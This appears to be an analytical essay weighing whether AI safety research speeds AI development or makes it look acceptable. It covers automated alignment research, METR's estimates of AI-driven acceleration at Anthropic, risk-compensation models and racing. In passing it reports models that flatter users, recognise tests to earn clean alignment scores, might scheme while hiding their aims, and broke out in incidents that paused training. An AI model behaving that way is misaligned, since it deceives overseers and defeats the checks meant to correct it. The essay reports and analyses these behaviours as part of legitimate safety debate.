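The critic also doubted that more skilful models would make a handover possible. People need to be able to trust AI systems before letting them do research that humans can't check. Present models can still flatter their users and behave dishonestly, and stronger training may bring worse problems. Since more capable models will probably become good at research anyway, the critic expected a lack of trust to delay the handover longer than a lack of skill. The critic therefore thought researchers should work on alignment directly, for example by learning how to stop models from recognising tests. This would help a handover as much as making models better at research, the critic argued, with less risk of speeding up AI.

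The defender replied that current models are already aligned well enough for extra skill to be useful. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, is much more helpful with alignment experiments than Opus 4.1 was. Some work on trust would also look much like ordinary capabilities work, because developers who want honest research agents need graders that the agents can't fool. The critic accepted that alignment work could have such side effects and gave RLHF as the standard example.

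Each of them is probably right about a different stage of the plan. When an agent runs an experiment, people can inspect the code and repeat the measurement, so a more skilful agent helps even if nobody fully trusts it. People can't check an agent's argument that a new kind of system will remain safe in the same way, so the plan depends more on trust as it gets closer to a full handoff.

Better conceptual reasoning could even make a model less trustworthy. *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* (williawa, 2026) argues that present models are already somewhat misaligned, and that their weak conceptual reasoning is a large part of what keeps them from scheming, which means pretending to share their developers' aims while secretly pursuing their own. If researchers remove this weakness, coherent schemers may appear sooner, and people will have less time to get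 useful work out of models that are good only at narrower tasks.

The proposal that williawa criticises had already described this danger as "a much more important downside than the effect on timelines". Its supporters nevertheless expected conceptual reasoning to help safety more than it helped scheming. If williawa is right, the skill's separation from AI development offers little reassurance, because a model might become much better at working out what it wants and how to hide it without becoming any better at building its successor.

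### Whether automation favours safety

Automation can speed up safety research and still leave the world less prepared, because it also shortens the time until AGI. Suppose AGI would be T months away at the old pace. If automation multiplies the pace of capabilities progress by c and the pace of safety research by s, then:

safety research completed before AGI = T × s / c

The result is in months of work at the old pace. With T at 24 and c at 2, AGI arrives in 12 months:

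| Speed-up of safety research (s) | Safety research completed before AGI |
|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 12 months' worth |
| 1.5 | 18 months' worth |
| 2 | 24 months' worth |
| 3 | 36 months' worth |

Safety research has to speed up as much as capabilities research just to break even. Other preparation loses time in every row. A campaign for a new law, for example, has 12 months instead of 24. The critic conceded that AI labour could make up for much of the lost research time, but doubted that having the AI models of six months later would make it much easier to get a bill through Congress. Serial research has the same problem, because AI may not be able to speed it up.

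The best public estimate of c comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. They were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it.

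The estimate is very uncertain. Different analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is weak evidence about the messy judgement at the centre of the dispute over alignment research. The result still surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR also found no clear bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further.

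These figures can't be used to estimate s, and neither can Anthropic's figure of 26%, because it covers all of the company's AI R&D. The closest thing to a separate measure for safety is its share of computing power. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI R&D compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). This share measures effort in a single week, and some safety research needs little compute. It also depends on what the company counts as safety, which is hard to decide for work such as building better graders.

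A more useful measure would compare how much faster each kind of research has become. Researchers who want to monitor automation have suggested tracking metrics such as how staff divide their time and how often AI systems subvert oversight. Anthropic has promised to give outside evaluators access to its internal data, which could make such comparisons possible.

But publishing the evidence also has risks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is plausible, since details of what speeds up Anthropic's research would help its rivals, but the public cannot check the conclusions without that evidence. Outside tests of public models are a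 partial substitute, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

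## Whether safety research makes the current way of building AI look acceptable

Safety research that fails can still benefit an AI company if people believe it is working. Critics who say the field normalises the current way of building AI make four claims, any of which could be true without the others. They say safety work gives false assurance about dangerous systems, lends the companies legitimacy, draws people and attention away from other approaches and from efforts to halt development, and removes failures that would otherwise have delayed deployment.

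### False assurance

Gabriel Alfour, who devised a campaign for the group ControlAI to brief lawmakers on superintelligence, thinks people who evaluate AI models face a dilemma. If they miss some of what a model can do, they create "unwarranted confidence" that it is safe. If they find everything, they have worked out in public how to get more out of the model, which is capabilities research. He expects evaluators to miss a lot, because people keep discovering new uses for existing models. Much of the skill of coding agents such as Claude Code, for instance, comes from the software around the model. A reassuring test result would hold for five years only if the evaluators were better at drawing out a model's abilities than the engineers of the next five years.

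The dilemma applies mainly to reassuring results. A test that catches a model breaking out of its environment is useful even if it misses other dangers. Safety researchers have also shown that their own tests can give false assurance. For example, Anthropic's team showed that Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect alignment score depended on the model recognising the tests.

False assurance would do the most harm if failures arrived suddenly. Suppose safety researchers fix every problem in today's models, and a later model then gains an ability, such as recognising when someone is testing it, that creates a new kind of failure. After selling a series of safe and profitable products, its developers would expect this one to be safe too. If failures grow gradually instead, fixing today's problems reduces harm at each stage and gives developers some warning of what comes next.

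The people who lead safety research at the companies do not claim to have solved alignment. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. His colleague Samuel Marks, posting in a personal capacity, described existing techniques as "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

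These statements are good evidence about the state of the research, since the people who made them know it firsthand and their employers were preparing to sell shares to the public. They are much weaker evidence about how large the danger is. Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate, though not an unusual one. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI.

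The statements also don't show what the public believes. Executives at both companies were saying at the same time that more powerful models seem to follow their users' intentions better, at least most of the time, and a politician who wants reassurance can still find it in those remarks.

### Legitimacy

In *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, Remmelt Ellen argues that looking serious about safety helps companies recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and sell products. Attractive pictures of a network's inner workings can do this whether or not they make a model safer.

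Ellen gives other reasons for staying away. He thinks safety researchers can't catch up, because their colleagues keep making the models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world. Their techniques help turn models into products, and their findings about dangerous abilities can inspire other people to build them. Competition also changes what a company asks of its staff. DeepMind merged with Google Brain to do more commercial research, OpenAI partnered with Microsoft, and Anthropic told investors it would build a model ten times more capable. Managers can assign researchers work they never signed up for and dismiss those who refuse.

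Much of Ellen's criticism concerns 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation whose job board lists positions at AI companies, including some outside safety research. One reader suggested that an organisation known for helping people do good lends some of its reputation to every company it recommends. 80,000 Hours replied that a job at one of these companies, even outside safety, can be the best career step for some people. In an article on the subject, it tells readers to take "an enormous amount of care". Ellen answered that many applicants go from the listing to the application form without seeing the article, and asked for a warning beside each listing.

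The usual defence is that someone less careful would otherwise take the job. Another reader argued that the replacement would probably be less skilled and less worried about safety, while the company would still advertise its safety work almost as effectively. Members of an organisation gradually come to share beliefs, so it matters whether some of them keep arguing persuasively that AI is dangerous. This reader even recommended capabilities jobs, because managers may find a worried engineer harder to dismiss than a worried safety specialist. DeepMind's history gives the defence some support, since its safety researchers won more freedom to discuss extinction.

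Ellen thinks this treats a collective decision as an individual one. A single refusal changes little, but if 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending these jobs, a whole community would notice. He would rather the companies hired less talented people. Alfour argues that if people who worry about AI are reluctant to work for a company, it has to offer them something extra, which he calls a safety premium. A steady supply of willing safety researchers reduces that premium.

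Both sides could be right, since an employer may easily replace one applicant who refuses a job but may struggle to replace several hundred who refuse together. The defence is therefore stronger for someone deciding whether to accept an offer than for an organisation that advises thousands of people.

Some of the criticism comes from within the field. *Big Picture AI Safety* describes interviews conducted with 17 AI safety specialists between March 2023 and February 2024. Five thought that the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably bad, and three complained that the safety community was too cosy with them. Daniel Filan said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong". Jamie Bernardi thought OpenAI might have done more good than harm, because ChatGPT had made policymakers pay attention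 to AI.

The interviewer chose people partly for their diversity of opinion, and nobody from MIRI was available. The subject didn't come up in every interview, so the other 12 didn't necessarily approve of the companies. The results show that experienced researchers take the criticism seriously, but they don't show how many agree with it. Also, most of these complaints were about founding and supporting companies, which is a larger step than publishing a paper on interpreting their models.

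### Warnings from inside the companies

Safety-minded employees can also damage a company's reputation by telling the public what they know. When Ellen asked why no researcher had yet blown the whistle, someone who defended working at AI companies replied that there was nothing to disclose while models were still too weak to threaten humanity. The defender expected people to speak up once the danger was real. Ellen wanted them to act much earlier, for example by revealing which copyrighted or illegal material the companies had trained on, because this evidence could support lawsuits before the companies became too powerful to restrain.

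In July 2026, more than 1,300 people at frontier AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow down automated AI development. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of researching model training there and at OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He said that OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would act as responsibly. He urged other researchers to call for different conditions.

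Hubinger's post about the risk of extinction was a public reply agreeing with Coxon. Marks added that employees worried more the more senior they were, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

Such testimony shows what some well-informed people believe, and that working for an AI company has not stopped them from saying it. But the people who post or resign are self-selected, so they may not be typical of their colleagues. They mostly gave opinions about a race that outsiders could already see, and disclosed few hidden facts. Coxon complained that the companies were racing, but his resignation doesn't show whether safety research had made the race worse. Ellen could point out that people who think their employer's technology may kill everyone are still working on it. Defenders of safety jobs could reply that the warnings got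 attention because they came from insiders.

The practical effect so far has been limited. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training while they investigated break-ins by their models, but OpenAI started training a considerably stronger model on 28 August. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits. If he is right, a company can gain credit for its researchers' candour while opposing the rules their warnings seem to call for.

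### Attention for other approaches

Researchers who work on making today's models safer could be doing something else. *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026) criticises most AI policy organisations for caring too much about looking respectable. Many experts told Alfour that politicians were not ready to hear about extinction, superintelligence or binding regulation. ControlAI raised these subjects anyway, and in a little over a year it briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, 112 of whom supported its campaign.

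That is a striking result for a small organisation, and it suggests others had been too timid. But supporting a campaign is much easier for a lawmaker than passing a law that holds back a major industry. And because Alfour's complaint is about policy organisations, it doesn't show that technical research crowded out campaigning.

The interviews in *Big Picture AI Safety* offer more direct evidence. Three people said that the field had long underestimated public campaigning and government policy. Holly Elmore suspected that many researchers wanted the solution to be technical because they enjoyed technical work. But three people thought campaigning for a pause was a mistake, and only one supported it. Nora Belrose argued that a pause would force alignment researchers to test their ideas on weak models, make progress more abrupt once the pause ended, and push AI development into places with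 looser rules. So some researchers neglect the campaign for a pause because they think a pause would do harm.

Other critics want more theoretical work, which does less to improve the companies' products. But nine of the 17 people interviewed thought the field had relied too heavily on abstract arguments, and four said the same of its research. Adrià Garriga-Alonso said that past projects based only on theory "did not work that well", and expected the same of current ones. Hubinger now prefers experiments, but he defended MIRI's early theoretical work on the grounds that nobody then had a capable general-purpose model to experiment on.

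Few people ever worked on such theory, so its lack of results may be due more to too little effort than to the approach being unpromising. MIRI later stopped funding technical research and turned to public advocacy because its leaders thought the research could no longer produce results in time. Their decision gives more support to critics who want to halt development than to those who want a return to theory.

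### The division over racing

In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (Tegmark, 2025), the physicist Max Tegmark writes that the safety community has split into two camps. He describes Camp A as people who consider superintelligence inevitable and want their own company or country to build it first, as safely as possible. Camp B opposes the race because it could end in extinction, loss of control or tyranny. He says Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments by companies, while Camp B wants binding safety standards like those for medicines.

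Tegmark's main evidence is two public statements. Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis signed a 2023 statement about the risk of extinction from AI. In 2025, Tegmark invited the heads of all the leading American AI companies to sign a statement against building superintelligence until people could do so safely and the public wanted it. None of them signed. He also reported that somebody at one of the top companies would have signed but feared the effect on his career.

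An OpenAI employee gave a different reason for not signing. He thought nobody could clearly separate work on superintelligence from other AI research. A ban would therefore probably drive development into secrecy, which he considered terrible for safety. He encouraged colleagues who disagreed with him to sign and did not expect them to suffer for it, although other participants pointed out that he couldn't promise this.

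Several readers thought that asking people to choose a side would harden the division. One fit neither camp. He wanted countries to try for a global agreement and safety researchers to prepare in case it failed, but he did not think a relatively responsible developer should stop alone. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply to Tegmark, also treats stopping the race and preparing for it as compatible. It argues that preparation gets far more money than efforts to stop the race, so even people who doubt that a halt is possible could do more good by supporting one. It blames conformity for their reluctance, arguing that some people at AI companies have talked themselves into believing they must win the race, and that sincere safety researchers pick up this attitude by working alongside them.

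Normalisation could plausibly spread this way, but the evidence is anecdotal. In a poll of 39 people on a forum for effective altruists, 60% wanted AGI never to be built or wanted a pause, either immediately or after some future event, and only 5% wanted to speed up AI in a safe American lab. The critic who had prompted the poll replied that these people did not control the movement's money, which he thought investments in Anthropic had corrupted.

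The case for racing depends partly on what the winner would gain. In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues call the belief that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming strategic superiority the "dominance doctrine". *Against racing to AGI* questions whether the winner would dominate completely, and argues that racing makes technical safety research less likely to work. If racing does have that effect, safety researchers who accept the race as inevitable are making their own task harder.

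### Removing the failures that slow deployment

Nobody could sell a cleaning robot that occasionally killed a baby. If safety researchers fix the fault, the company can sell the robot and use the revenue to build a more capable one. Fixing the fault is good if it was the only danger, but harmful if the more capable robot has a worse fault that nobody has noticed. A company also suffers only part of the harm from a catastrophe, so it will accept more risk than is good for everyone else. Safety research that brings the risk just below the company's limit could therefore lead it to release a system that it should have kept in the laboratory.

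Defenders of safety research reply that companies would have deployed AI anyway, since customers want reliable AI and companies will pay engineers to provide it. Without safety research, developers might also seek profit by making models more capable instead. And companies sometimes release models that behave poorly, as happened with Bing Chat.

Economists call the general effect risk compensation. A well-known 1975 study by Sam Peltzman concluded that drivers largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. *Notes on risk compensation* applies the idea to a single AI company, which chooses how capable a system to deploy:

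chance of survival = e^(−C/S)

value to the company = chance of survival × (C + k)

C is the system's capability, measured by its benefit to the company, S is the amount of safety work, and k is how much worse a catastrophe is than life without the system. The company does best by choosing C = S − k, or by deploying nothing if S is below k. Suppose k is 1. With 2 units of safety work, the company chooses a capability of 1, and the chance of survival is 61%. If safety work doubled and the company kept capability at 1, the chance would rise to 78%. But the company raises capability to 3, which lowers the chance to 47%.

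This result depends on the company always having something to gain from more capability. Suppose that nothing above 3 is of any further use to it:

| Safety work | Capability chosen, no limit | Chance of survival | Capability chosen, limit of 3 | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 3 | 69% |
| 16 | 15 | 39% | 3 | 83% |

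Once the company has reached its limit, more safety work simply makes the system safer. Similarly, early improvements to aircraft led to more crashes by making people willing to fly at all, but later ones made each flight much safer.

Competition adds another reason to take risks. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states racing to deploy a new technology. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait and learn more. A disaster gives both states a payoff of −1, losing the race gives −e, and winning gives 0. They call e the enmity between the rivals. It is always below 1, so each state would rather lose the race than have a disaster.

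In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state starts ahead. Deploying the safer version carries a 5% risk of disaster. Each state has a 25% chance per period of reaching the next level of knowledge, and the leader needs only one more level to deploy the technology without any risk. The states' behaviour changes when the risk of the most powerful version passes about 17% and again at about 20%. The model's rules then give the overall chance that the race ends in disaster:

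| Risk of deploying the most powerful version | What the rivals do | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait. If the laggard catches up, both deploy the safer version. | 3.7% |
| 18% | The leader deploys the safer version and the laggard waits. If the laggard catches up, both deploy the most powerful version. | 9.4% |
| 16% | Both deploy the most powerful version immediately. | 17.1% |
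| 6% | Both deploy the most powerful version immediately. | 6.4% |

When the most powerful version carries a 22% risk of disaster, for example, the leader has a 57% chance of mastering the technology before the laggard catches up, and so winning safely. Otherwise, the laggard catches up and both states deploy the safer version, which leads to disaster 8.7% of the time. The overall risk is therefore 0.43 × 8.7%, or 3.7%. Safety research that reduced the risk of the most powerful version from 22% to 16% would make a disaster more than four times as likely, because neither state would hold back any longer. Reducing that risk below 16% helps, but even at 6% the race is more dangerous than it was at 22%.

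In the model, safety work reliably reduces the danger when rivals are already deploying the most powerful versions of their AI. Rivals deploy these versions over a wider range of risks when enmity is high, so bitter rivals are less likely to cancel out a safety improvement. Lower enmity never raises the overall risk, so improving relations is a safer choice than a partial technical fix.

The model is a limited guide to AI companies because it assumes that both sides know the risks exactly, and because Stafford and colleagues focus on the least dangerous outcome that rational rivals could reach. A company that underestimates the danger may deploy early with or without advances in safety. Research that corrects this mistake by showing how dangerous an AI system is could lead to more caution.

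A reader of *Notes on risk compensation* doubted that risk compensation applied to AI, because fear wasn't holding anyone back much. If companies are already going as fast as they can, safety work can't make them go faster. The author agreed, but expected restraint to become more common as systems became more dangerous. The pauses of 2026 suggest that this has begun. A quick fix for the fault behind a pause would let training resume sooner, so risk compensation is probably a more serious concern now than when models were weaker. The notes recommend safety work that helps more with systems companies would deploy anyway than with more powerful ones they are still afraid to release.

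### Whether careful companies fall behind

Some safety methods slow down the companies that use them. In 2026, an advocate of AI regulation argued that such methods could put the most reckless company in the lead. The argument has four premises:

- Companies with more capable AI also improve it faster.
- Companies with higher safety standards improve their AI more slowly.
- Reckless companies are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
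- Without strong regulation, careful companies adopt more new safety methods than reckless ones.

If all four are true, the leading company will be most reckless when safety research is strong and regulation is weak. Careful companies fall slightly behind with each new safeguard they adopt, and the gap then widens as investors and AI-assisted research favour the leader.

METR's evidence that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research somewhat supports the first premise. But companies that are behind can hire their rivals' staff and copy their published methods, and the advocate admits that the top companies still have similar capabilities.

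The advocate considers the second premise the weakest. Safety tests use computing power, and a failed test may force a company to retrain its model. A careful company may also turn down profitable work, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the US Department of Defense. The government then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which kept federal contractors from using its products. But a safety method can be cheap and popular with customers, as RLHF was, and a reputation for caution has evidently not prevented commercial success. Anthropic, which has long presented itself as the company most concerned about safety, was reportedly seeking a stock market valuation of nearly $2 trillion in September 2026, while OpenAI was seeking more than $1 trillion.

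The third premise is close to a definition of recklessness, though outsiders may find it hard to tell which companies are reckless. Whether the fourth holds depends on the safety method. Reckless companies have good reason to adopt a technique that improves their product, so it spreads to every company and may speed them all up. But they have little reason to adopt a test that only delays a release, so the burden of such precautions may fall only on careful companies. The argument therefore applies mainly to safety research with few commercial side effects, the kind that Hendrycks recommends.

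Falling behind could also make a careful company less careful. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind but can still win takes more risks than it would in an even race, if it badly wants to avoid losing. A company that believes only it can be trusted with superintelligence fits this description well.

The advocate would spend more on policy, taking money from research if necessary, so that the same standards apply to everyone. Regulators would still need technical researchers to tell them which standards are worth enforcing. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, David Krueger wanted researchers to show policymakers that nobody understands how neural networks work internally, and to give them convincing demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. He thought people outside the field tend to fill gaps in their knowledge with "wildly optimistic assumptions". Such research makes the current way of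 building AI look less acceptable, and a law based on it would slow reckless companies as well as careful ones.
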